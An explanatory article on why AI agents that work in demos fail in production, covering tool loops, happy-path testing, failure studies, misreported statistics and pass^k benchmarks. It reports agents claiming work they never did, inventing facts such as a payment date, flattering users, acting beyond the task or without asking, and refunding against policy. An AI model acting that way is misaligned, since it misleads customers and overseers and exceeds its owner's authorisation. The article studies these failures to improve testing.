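# Why AI agents that work in demos fail in production: wrong tool calls, wrong data, unauthorised actions and the limits of happy-path testing

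## What does an agent do, and what is a happy-path test?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text in response to text) that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result, and repeats this until it stops. The developer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent differs from a chatbot in having tools. With access to a shop's software, for example, it can look up a customer's order for a kettle and refund the money, while a chatbot can only explain how to return it. Companies already run agents at scale to write code, do research, operate computers and talk to customers, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

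An agent can complete a rehearsed task in a demo and still fail with real customers. It may call the wrong tool, report data it never received, or take an action nobody authorised. These failures are easier to understand once it's clear which work the model does and which work ordinary software does.

### The loop

The model only produces text. Around it sits the harness, the software that supplies instructions and tools, executes calls and returns results. One pass through the loop goes like this:

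1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool, and the conversation so far. A tool description consists of a name, some lines on what the tool does and when to use it, and a specification of the arguments it takes.
2. The model emits a message to the user, or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its arguments. Sometimes it emits both.
3. If there is a call, the harness executes it, for instance by querying the order database. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two.
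4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which again emits a message or a call.

The loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on turns or spending. In a support chat, the customer's next message restarts the loop.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model doesn't see a tool's code either, only the description that the developers wrote and whatever result comes back. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the harness's tool descriptions are added to the model's instructions as text, in a format familiar to the model from its training. To the model, a refund tool is therefore a name and a few lines of prose, and choosing it over a cancellation tool means producing one string of characters instead of another.

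Developers can set the harness to block a tool outright or to hold certain calls until a person approves them. When a call is refused, the model receives a rejection instead of a result and typically tries something else or reports that it couldn't proceed, according to Anthropic. The harness also controls what the model sees. During a long run, it may replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which can lose specific instructions from early on.

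Refunding an order takes an agent several steps. *Deeper Dive* (Moore, 2026) points out that requesting a tool, executing it successfully and using its result correctly are different things, and any of them can fail while the others go well. The model can produce a correctly formed refund request just as the payment system goes down, so no money moves. Or the call can succeed but the model misreads the result, for example by mistaking an order's total for the price of one item.

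The backend state shows whether money moved. It consists of the records in the systems an agent works on, such as orders, payments and tickets. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. To find out what happened along the way, engineers read the trace, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

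### A refund that works

Take an invented online shop whose support agent has five tools.

| Tool | What it does | Records it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| find_order | Looks up items, prices, payment and delivery dates | None |
| change_order | Changes the address, or swaps or removes items that haven't shipped | Order, sometimes payment |
| cancel_order | Cancels everything in an order that hasn't shipped, and repays it | Order, payment |
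| refund_order | Pays back the price of a delivered item | Order, payment |
| escalate | Hands the conversation to a human colleague, with a note | Ticket |

The agent's instructions include the shop's refund policy:

> Refund an item if it arrived damaged and the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery. Refund the price of that item only, to the card the customer used. Before you refund, tell the customer the item and the amount, and wait for a yes. For items that haven't shipped, change or cancel the order instead. Escalate refunds above €100 and anything this policy doesn't cover.

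A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived with a cracked lid and asks for the money back. The agent calls find_order with 4417. The harness queries the database and returns the record, which lists a kettle for €38, delivered six days ago, and a tea tin for €12, still in the warehouse. The customer bought both with the same card. This call only reads data, so the backend state hasn't changed yet.

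The case fits the policy, so the agent asks the customer whether to refund €38 to the card. The customer says yes. The agent calls refund_order with order 4417, the kettle and €38 as arguments. The harness passes the request to the payment system, which creates the refund and returns a refund number with the status "pending". The payments table now has a new entry for €38, and the kettle's line in the order has changed from "delivered" to "refunded". The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way. The model makes no further calls, so the loop stops.

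*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop much like this one, with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has seven tools that write to the records and eight that don't, one of which transfers the customer to a human. It must follow a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if the final database matches the one that correct handling would have left and the customer has received the information they asked for.

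### The happy path

In that refund, the request was clear, every tool worked, and the agent had nothing to refuse. Software testers call a sequence like this the happy path.

The idea goes back to use cases, short written descriptions of what a system should do for somebody, which Ivar Jacobson introduced in 1986. A use case has a main scenario, in which things go straightforwardly, followed by a list of conditions under which they go differently. Jacobson and Cockburn's *Use Cases are Essential* includes one from a real project, for placing an order. Its main scenario has two steps: a clerk identifies the customer, the item and the quantity, and the system accepts and queues the order. The conditions cover customers with low credit and goods that are low on stock. In the original version, someone had written that a "preferred" customer with low credit gets credit anyway, but nobody had asked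 what should happen to other customers with low credit. The main scenario would have worked without an answer, but when somebody finally asked, it took several days to find one.

Winters (2005), in *Use Case Terminology*, says that analysts write the main scenario of a use case, also called the "basic flow" or "happy day scenario", on the assumption that no errors or alternatives exist. A happy-path test runs such a scenario by giving the software a known input and checking for an expected output. According to TechTarget's *What is happy path testing?*, the test is tightly scripted and doesn't try to reproduce real-world conditions. Its opposite, negative testing, uses unexpected conditions to make sure that the software doesn't do something it shouldn't.

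A demo is a happy-path test in front of an audience, and the presenter controls many of the conditions. The presenter uses wording that has worked before. Order 4417 exists because someone put it into the database for the demo, with one damaged item, a recent delivery date and a price well under the limit for escalation. The payment system is a test copy that always responds. If the agent asks something odd, the presenter can rephrase the request or start over. Kompassify's *The Happy Path* (2026), a guide by a company that sells software for introducing new users to a product, describes demos of ordinary products in the same way, with data in the account, working connections to other systems and a presenter who knows what to click in which order. Kompassify doesn't consider this dishonest, but it means that a demo is evidence that the product can work, and much weaker evidence that it will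 work in the buyer's everyday use.

### Three ways for the same refund to go wrong

Suppose the customer words the request a little differently: "The kettle came cracked. Please cancel it and give me my money back." The agent responds to the word "cancel" by calling cancel_order for order 4417. The call is well formed, and the software accepts it because part of the order hasn't shipped. The shop cancels the tea tin, which the customer wanted, refunds €12 for it, and keeps the €38 for the broken kettle. This is a wrong tool call, and anyone who compares the records with the request can see it.

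In another run, the agent makes the same calls as in the successful run, but the customer also asks when the money will arrive. The result of refund_order contained a refund number and the word "pending", but no date. The agent answers that the money will be in the account on Thursday. It used the right tool and the records are correct, but the customer now expects the payment on a date that no system supplied. This is wrong data, and finding it requires comparing the agent's messages with the results in the trace, because checking the records won't reveal it.

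Made-up data can also affect the agent's later actions. If the agent invents a price, the customer may agree to a refund based on it, and the agent then passes that price as an argument in its next tool call. Yao and colleagues report this kind of failure in their simulated shop, where wrong information from the agent, such as a wrong price, can derail the rest of the customer's request.

A refund would be unauthorised if the kettle had been delivered 41 days ago, because the shop's policy gives customers 30 days. In this version, the customer is polite and keeps asking, and the agent calls refund_order. It picks the right tool for the customer's request, refunds the right amount and reports the refund truthfully. The refund goes through because refund_order doesn't check dates. The agent had permission, in the sense that the software let it make the call, but it had no authorisation from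 the shop.

That gap between software and policy is normal in such systems. In τ-bench, the tools' code rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the simulated airline's baggage rules exist only in the policy text, so the agent has to apply them itself when it fills in how many bags the passenger pays for.

People can also disagree about what an agent's owner has authorised. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task from the successor to τ-bench, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to help the customer. The test scored this as a failure. Anthropic thinks it was the better solution for the user, which may well be true, but an airline might agree that it was a failure.

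Real failures don't always fit these categories neatly. Yao and colleagues read through 36 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They attributed 55% to a wrong argument or wrong information, 25% to a wrong decision, where the agent misunderstood a rule and made the wrong type of call, and 19% to partly completed requests. The model is too old for the percentages to be a good guide to current agents, but the study is still useful because it includes cases that the kettle example doesn't cover. An agent can leave a job half done without calling the wrong tool, using wrong data or exceeding its authority. And a call to the right tool with a wrong argument could count as a wrong call or as wrong data, depending on where the bad value came from.

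### What demos are good for

A happy-path test is still the right test to run first. web.dev's *Defining test cases and priorities*, a guide for web developers, recommends starting there because users notice errors there soonest. If the agent can't refund a cracked kettle under ideal conditions, there's no point in testing what it does on day 41.

A demo can show whether an agent can do a task at all, which is worth knowing when the task is new. Anthropic separates this from a later question, "Can we still do this reliably?", which it asks about agents already in use. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, describes how to test this for a travel agent. The test would run the agent 1,000 times, with the request phrased in different ways and the booking systems failing occasionally, and count how many bookings succeed. One successful demo gives almost no information about that number.

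## How often do deployed agents fail, as far as anyone knows?

The failure rate of the shop's support agent would be the number of requests it handled wrongly in a month divided by the number it received. The shop can get the total from its logs, but to count the failures, somebody has to compare conversations with the records and the policy. They have to include conversations that left the customer happy, because a customer who was wrongly given a refund 41 days after delivery has no reason to complain.

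Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for any broad set of deployed agents. The field evidence comes from a survey of people who build agents, one developer's record of failures in a single system, and two large collections of complaints and bug reports. This evidence is fairly good for learning how agents fail but poor for estimating how often they do.

### What the builders report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. It uses only the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. These systems work in 26 fields, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services.

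The biggest challenge in development was "core technical performance", a category that covers reliability, robustness and scalability. It was the top priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Most of the agents (68%) take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than 5, which would be more than enough for the kettle refund.

Seventy-four percent of the systems rely on people to evaluate the agent's work, which Pan and colleagues describe as the main method. That figure is less reliable than the others because only 31 respondents answered the question. They could choose several methods, and 39% combined human checks with evaluation by a language model. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results. Some can't easily build one because they learn about mistakes late. For example,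 one team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval, and its errors show up as financial losses or delays for patients.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams get agents into production despite reliability problems by restricting what the agents can break. One team's agent investigates outages but can only write a report for an engineer. Other teams let the agent make changes in an isolated copy of the system, where ordinary software checks them first. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, who can spot an error before it reaches a customer.

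These restrictions make it harder to judge the agents from a deployment with few reported failures. If a colleague at the shop had to approve every refund, the model would still have made its mistake on day 41, but the colleague would have rejected the draft and it wouldn't appear among the shop's wrong refunds.

None of the study's 13 findings is a failure rate. The sample wouldn't support one, because Pan and colleagues set out to study teams behind successful systems and recruited them through their own contacts, online groups and events for agent builders. A team that had withdrawn a failing agent would have had no deployed system to report on. The researchers ask readers not to treat their numbers as "fixed prevalence estimates".

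### Twenty-two failures that set off no alarm

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a much smaller case in much more detail. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant built on language models. Its roughly 40 scheduled jobs collect notes and news, summarise them and send the results over chat apps. Wu had protected it with 4,286 unit tests (small automated tests of single pieces of code) and 827 other automated checks.

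Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 failures counted as incidents, meaning that each reached the live system, continued for some time while every automated indicator showed that all was well, and ended with a full written investigation. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Within them, Wu counted at least 28 occasions on which an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form.

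| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1 | The live machine lacked a command that a safety wrapper needed, so the wrapper reported every tool as unavailable |
| The design rested on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| The error got lost on its way to a person | 5 | Three programs in a row dropped the cause of a fault, and the alert read only "Bad Gateway" |
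| The system presented invented content as fact | 4 | A digest announced a software release that never happened |
| Somebody skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool was blind | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran, because nobody had scheduled it |

One of the four fabrications began when a single malformed character in a web page cut a request short and the server returned an error. A logging function then wrote the error messages into the place where the job stored its findings. The model had instructions to look for connections among the findings, so it used the error messages to write a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system sent this out as a routine digest.

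The shortest incident started with a side effect, a change that an agent leaves in the records, intended or not. After finishing a task, the agent saved a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software reserved that file for its own use, and text in it made the model answer with only a confirmation code. Another component removed that code from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies for 13 hours. In the longest incident, which did not involve a model, the operating system had blocked backups to an external disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, whose empty output looked normal.

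Most of the incidents outside the fabrication class look like ordinary software problems, and one of the four fabrications came from a script that replaced the model when a call failed. Much of the unreliability people see in agents may therefore come from the software around them.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing that something seemed off. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test catches is by definition not silent. But Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the automated checks in place at the time would not have fully caught any of them. The checks Wu added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from recurring.

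The incidents all come from one system with one unusually attentive operator. Wu sorted them with Claude, the Anthropic model that also drafted the paper, and no outsider checked the sorting. Failures that were still silent in June are missing, so the true maximum could be well over 60 days. Dividing the 22 incidents by the number of jobs that ran wouldn't give a failure rate either, because a single incident might spoil anything from one message to every run for weeks.

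### Complaints and bug reports

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied user complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding agents and models run at home, from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find posts in which an agent had approached a task in a way its user didn't expect, and excluded cases where the agent wasn't able to do the job. This left 4,367 posts describing 6,623 separate failures.

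In 10.3% of these failures, the agent reported something it hadn't done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it. Testers call this a false success if the records show that the task isn't complete. They can count such cases in a laboratory because they know what the records should contain. Three other complaints were more common on Reddit: agents kept running without getting anywhere (15.4%), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) or departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%). Agents did work outside the requested task in 7.5% of the failures and took consequential actions without asking first in 4.2%.

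The share of posts classed as failures, 4,367 of 163,487 or 2.7%, does not measure how often agents fail at tasks. Many of the posts are questions or success stories, users don't post about every edit that goes well, and the language model that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people checked by hand. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it would stay the same if agents became ten times as reliable and every kind of failure fell by the same proportion.

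Mittal and colleagues tested how closely complaints match experience. They showed descriptions of failures to 73 heavy users of agents and asked which ones had happened to them. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the ranking by experience barely correlated with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, but it made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so some of the mismatch could be noise, but the result is still a good reason not to read complaint counts as frequencies.

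The same people judged the more serious failures harder to notice. The most damaging failures may therefore draw the fewest complaints, because people don't post about failures they haven't noticed.

Developers' bug reports show a different mix of failures from research papers. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) draws on 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults in it. An outside service or tool that didn't work was involved in 26.3% of the GitHub failures and 2.8% of those in the papers. Misuse of a tool by the agent accounted for 14.9% on GitHub and 2.8% in the papers. Planning failures were more common in the papers, at 8.1% compared with 0.7% on GitHub.

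That could mean that researchers study the wrong problems. Or developers may report broken connections more often because these produce error messages they can paste into a bug report, while bad plans often don't. Li and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart and say that the shares they report aren't estimates of how common each failure is. The GitHub material ends in August 2025, so it describes agents built on much weaker models than today's.

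In the largest group of GitHub failures, 771 cases in which an agent was carrying out actions, 61% of the faults lay outside the agent. If the shop's refund call fails, the model may have passed a wrong argument or the payment system may be down, and the customer can't tell which. Wu's incidents also suggest that faults often lie outside the agent.

### Why none of this adds up to a rate

The gaps in this evidence bias it in different directions. Annoyed users post more than satisfied ones, which makes agents look worse than they are. Surveys of running systems leave out the agents that companies have switched off, and every source leaves out the failures that nobody noticed. Both omissions make agents look better than they are. Since the size of each effect is unknown, there's no sensible way to correct for them.

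Companies tend to publish good news about their own agents. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) reviews agents at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, reports that an agent cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds in an internal test. That figure measures speed, but a technician would also want to know how often the diagnosis is right.

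Measuring an agent's failure rate isn't especially hard. Suppose the shop picks 200 of last month's conversations at random, and a colleague who knows the policy checks each one against the records. If six are wrong, the estimated rate is 3%, and the true rate is probably between roughly 1% and 6%. At least two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do something similar. A language model scores each output, and experts review the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. Some companies therefore probably know their failure rates but don't publish them.

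### Where the circulating percentages come from

The claim that 80% of agent demos fail in production doesn't seem to rest on any count of demos. The closest claim is a line from RAND, an American research institute, that "by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail". RAND didn't produce those estimates. Its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects in general fail, not agents specifically. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* correctly attributes the number to research that RAND cites.

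Other retellings are less accurate. MyBusinessFuture, a business website, credits RAND with a "meta-analysis" of 65 company AI initiatives, 80.3% of which failed. It apparently confuses RAND's 65 interviewees with projects. The percentage can't be a simple share of 65 projects anyway, because 52 failures would be 80.0% and 53 would be 81.5%.

An older figure of 85% has a similar history. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* tentatively traces it to a 2018 forecast by Gartner, a technology market research company. Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Writers turned this into the different claim that 85% of projects fail to deliver, and neither version is a measurement.

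In a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at MIT, about a quarter of the organisations that piloted a custom AI tool put one into production successfully, meaning that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit within six months. The best-known failure figure, that 95% of AI pilots fail, comes from the same report and spread after coverage in the magazine Fortune. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, went back to the report and found that 60% of the organisations had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production successfully. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot.

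Another result from the same report contradicts the headline failure rate of 95%. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), tools that companies bought succeeded 67% of the time, and tools they built themselves succeeded a third as often, or about 22%. Any mix of the two groups would succeed at least 22% of the time, so the overall success rate can't be 5% unless the report used a different definition of success. An overall success rate of 25% is possible only if nearly all the pilots were built in-house.

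Even the figure of a quarter is shaky. The report drew on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, and Wiblin thinks the 5% may represent two or three companies. A sample like that is weak evidence about whether agents succeed or fail. The people who wrote the report were also developing or selling the kind of agent software it recommends as a solution.

Agent9, a website that offers help with agent projects, states that 89% of agent pilots never reach production and credits a 2025 Gartner study. Inntech says "the other 89%" die at the proof-of-concept stage. The figure more likely comes from a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which HyperSense Software (2026) summarises. In that survey, 11% of organisations were using agents in production, 14% had something ready to deploy, 38% were running pilots and 30% were exploring the idea. The remaining 89% is therefore not a failure rate, because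 most of those organisations were still exploring or piloting agents or had one ready to deploy.

The 88% figure appears in the headline of an earlier HyperSense article, Negrea's *Why 88% of AI Agents Never Make It to Production*. The company's rewritten version concludes that no single failure rate fits every agent project, but the figure had already spread by then. *AI Agent Failure Rate*, from Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, applies "an estimated 88%" to agents that work in demos and then fail.

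Gartner did forecast, in June 2025, that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, citing rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Outlook Business' *Over 40% of Agentic AI Projects Will Be Scrapped by 2027* also reports a Gartner poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, of whom 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% conservatively. The poll asked about investment, so the 40% can't come from it and is best read as the analysts' judgement. A page from Loyola University Chicago widens the forecast to include projects that "fail to reach production". Even the original forecast isn't a failure rate for deployed agents, because a company could cancel an agent that handles every refund correctly but costs more than the staff it was meant to help.

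A few of the numbers do come from a stated survey. Gartner (2026) asked 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations in late 2025 and found that 28% of AI use cases fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, 20% failed outright, and the rest fell in between. The survey covered every kind of AI use in infrastructure and operations, and the managers were judging their own departments. Gartner (2025) is more directly about agents. Among marketing-technology leaders with agents in pilots or production, 45% said that vendors' agents fell short of the business performance they had expected, which can happen even if an agent never makes a wrong tool call.

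## Why can the same request succeed once and fail the next time?

If the shop's agent mishandled 3% of requests, it might be getting a few kinds of request wrong every time and the rest right, or getting every kind wrong occasionally. Testing each kind of request once would expose the first problem. An agent with the second problem would pass nearly every test and could later fail on the same requests.

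Real agents are a mixture of the two. The occasional failures are possible because a model often produces different outputs from the same input.

### Sampling and server load

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose the customer has asked the shop to "cancel" the cracked kettle, and the model is about to name a tool. If it gives "refund" a probability of 95% and "cancel" 5%, about one run in 20 will call the wrong tool, "cancel", even though the model, the instructions and the message are the same each time.

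Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. A lower temperature favours the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Even then, the same input often gives different outputs in practice, though in theory the output should always be the same.

The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three digits of precision, 1,230 plus 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 plus 8, which rounds to 1,240.

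*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the differing results mainly to changes in how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches because that is faster. The same request can therefore go through its additions in a different order at a busy moment than at a quiet one. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. Another common explanation is that graphics chips do many additions at once and combine them in whatever order they finish. The paper disputes that this is the main cause, because the company repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time.

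The rounding differences are tiny, so they only matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. At that point 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and the 992 split further at later near-ties.

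When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewrite also slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a speed test with a smaller model.

Identical outputs would let the shop's engineers reproduce a failed run, but they wouldn't make the agent more likely to be right. An agent that picks cancel_order for this message at temperature 0 would pick it every time, and a customer's slightly different wording would still give the model a different input.

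### How one early difference changes the rest of a run

Whether a biography of Feynman mentions Queens hardly matters, but a difference that small can grow in an agent's run, because each token becomes part of the input for the next and each action changes what the agent sees afterwards.

Two runs start from the message about the cracked kettle. In both, the agent looks up order 4417 and finds the delivered kettle and the tea tin that hasn't shipped. In the first run it asks, "Shall I refund €38 for the kettle?" In the second it asks, "Shall I cancel this and return your money?" The customer says yes both times because both questions sound like the original request.

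The first run ends with the correct refund. In the second, the conversation contains what looks like the customer's consent to a cancellation, which makes cancel_order the most likely next call. The agent makes that call, and the customer loses the tea tin. The agent may notice the mistake, but none of its five tools can restore a cancelled item. It can still refund the kettle, but a human has to fix the order.

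Most differences between runs do no harm. An agent can apologise in different words or look things up in a different order and still leave the same records. Yao and colleagues rely on this in τ-bench, a simulated shop where they repeat each task with the same customer instructions and database behaviour. Only the wording of the agent's and the simulated customer's messages varies, so a reliable agent should reach the same final records each time. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but had only about a 25% chance of passing the same task eight times in a row.

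### Three ways to count repeated attempts

That last figure is an example of pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced for agents. It belongs to a group of three measures:

- **pass@1** is the average share of single attempts that succeed.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

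Testers estimate these by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. For pass@1 they average c/n over all tasks. For the other two they use the following formulas, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the shop runs the kettle request five times and the agent succeeds three times. Five attempts make ten pairs. Three pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. Nine contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36% for pass^2, but with few attempts this method gives too high an estimate on average.

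For a whole set of tasks, pass^k depends on how the failures are spread. Here are three imaginary agents with the same pass@1:

| How the agent's successes are spread | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task succeeds 75% of the time | 75% | 99.6% | 32% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 50% of the time | 75% | 97% | 53% |
| Three quarters of the tasks always succeed, a quarter never do | 75% | 75% | 75% |

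For the first agent, pass^4 is 0.75 to the fourth power. For the second, the half of the tasks it completes reliably contributes 50 percentage points. It completes the other half four times in a row 6% of the time, which adds about 3 points. The third agent's results never vary, so repeating its tasks adds no information.

All three agents would fail a quarter of the shop's requests if customers brought these tasks equally often, so pass@1 is the right measure of how many requests go wrong. pass^k adds information about how well a success today predicts success on the same request tomorrow.

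pass@k came from code generation, where it makes sense to produce ten programs and keep one that passes the tests. Brooker (2026), an engineer who writes about distributed systems, accepts it for simple tasks with a reliable check and no person involved, but thinks that people should rarely use it and should justify it each time. He prefers pass^k for agents because they take several steps and people are only happy when all of them work. A support agent also can't discard its bad attempts, since each one may already have moved money or cancelled something.

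A presenter who can restart a demo until it works is in effect showing the audience pass@k. Given four tries at the same request, the first agent in the table would almost certainly succeed at least once, but it would get all four right only a third of the time.

### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, released in August 2026, applies these measures to office and customer-service work. It launched with results for 12 models and covered 18 as of 6 November. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe 507 tasks at five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. They modelled the tasks on confidential support cases from real companies and replaced the people and records with invented ones.

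Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, so an earlier attempt can't affect it. The customer's first message is always the same. After that, a language model plays the customer, giving at most ten replies and revealing more details only when the agent asks for them. The agent must follow a written policy, which ranges from 945 words at the shop to 3,684 at the booking company.

When the conversation ends, the software runs a terminal-state check, which inspects the records and ignores the steps the agent took. The attempt fails if a required change is missing or wrong, or if the agent changed anything else. In 30 tasks, a second check covers the final message. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent passes if the request is on the booking, the support ticket records the right resolution,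 and the agent told the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room.

Every model attempted each task 20 times, for 10,140 attempts in total. The agents mostly ran at temperature 1.0 and the simulated customer at 0.3, so both sides of the conversation varied. Sampling at that temperature probably matters far more than server load.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.50%, and its pass^20 was 47.53%. Kimi-K3, a model that anyone can download, fell much further, from 57.37% to 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller downloadable model, had a pass^20 of 10.93%, but it completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so a presenter who retried failed tasks could show it succeeding at about nine in ten.

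The published pass^20 figures aren't quite comparable with each other. Li, Ko and colleagues say that they raise each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes still counts as about a third of a task. They chose this because the unbiased formula gives zero to any task with a single failure, which makes it hard to tell weaker models apart. The figure for Opus 5, however, is exactly the share of tasks it passed all 20 times (241 of 507), so it apparently comes from the stricter formula. For GPT-5.4, Microsoft gives a strict 25.25% and the later paper 30.62%, both based on the same 128 perfect tasks. Plain counts avoid the problem:

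| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | Tasks never passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Opus 5's failures are heavily concentrated in certain tasks. It passed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would pass only about 0.03% of them that consistently, so probably none. The 106 tasks it never passed account for 62% of its failed attempts. On the remaining 160 tasks, it succeeded about 60% of the time.

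Kimi-K3 has the opposite pattern. Only 14% of its failed attempts were at tasks it never passed, and on four tasks in five it passed some attempts and failed others. Opus 5 would be easier for the shop to plan around even if the two had the same pass@1, because a few trial runs of each kind of request would reveal many of the ones it can't do. The shop could send those to a human colleague. Kimi-K3 might do well in the same trial runs and still fail on almost any kind of request later.

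GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 are too close on pass@1 to rank, given the uncertainty in both scores, but Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 but second on repeated success. Anyone choosing a model by its average score would miss these differences in consistency.

A task that a model never passes isn't necessarily too hard or badly designed. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so it passed at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 failed every time. Opus 5 may make the same wrong decision on each attempt. A model can also make a mistake often but not always. In a hotel task described in Microsoft's follow-up post, *ThinkingBox* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B ignored a rule about a manager's approval in 15 of 20 attempts.

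Some of the concentration comes from the type of work. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded in 69% of attempts at the shop and 8% at the car insurer. Even Opus 5's success rate ranged from 81% at the shop to 50% at the booking company. A company that tried either model on shop requests and then gave it other work would overestimate how well it handles the other work.

### How far to trust the repeated runs

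Twenty successes in a row don't show that a task is safe. An agent with a true success rate of 86% would still manage such a run about one time in 20. If the shop receives the request thousands of times a year, that rate would mean hundreds of failures.

pass^20 is also very sensitive to rare faults that have nothing to do with the model. Li, Ko and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts. In a sample of 9,157 conversations from their runs, 63 ended in a technical error, or about 0.7%. At that rate, a model that never made a mistake would pass all 20 attempts on only 87% of tasks. This is too small an effect to explain Kimi-K3's drop, but customers would notice the same faults in a real deployment.

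The simulated customer also adds some variation, for example when it invents a detail that leads the agent to the wrong record. Two language models checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% as unsupported by the facts it had. People who reviewed a sample agreed with only about half of the flags. For GPT-5.4, the checkers flagged about 53 replies in 1,000 conversations, but the model failed about a third of its attempts, so invented details can't explain most of its inconsistency.

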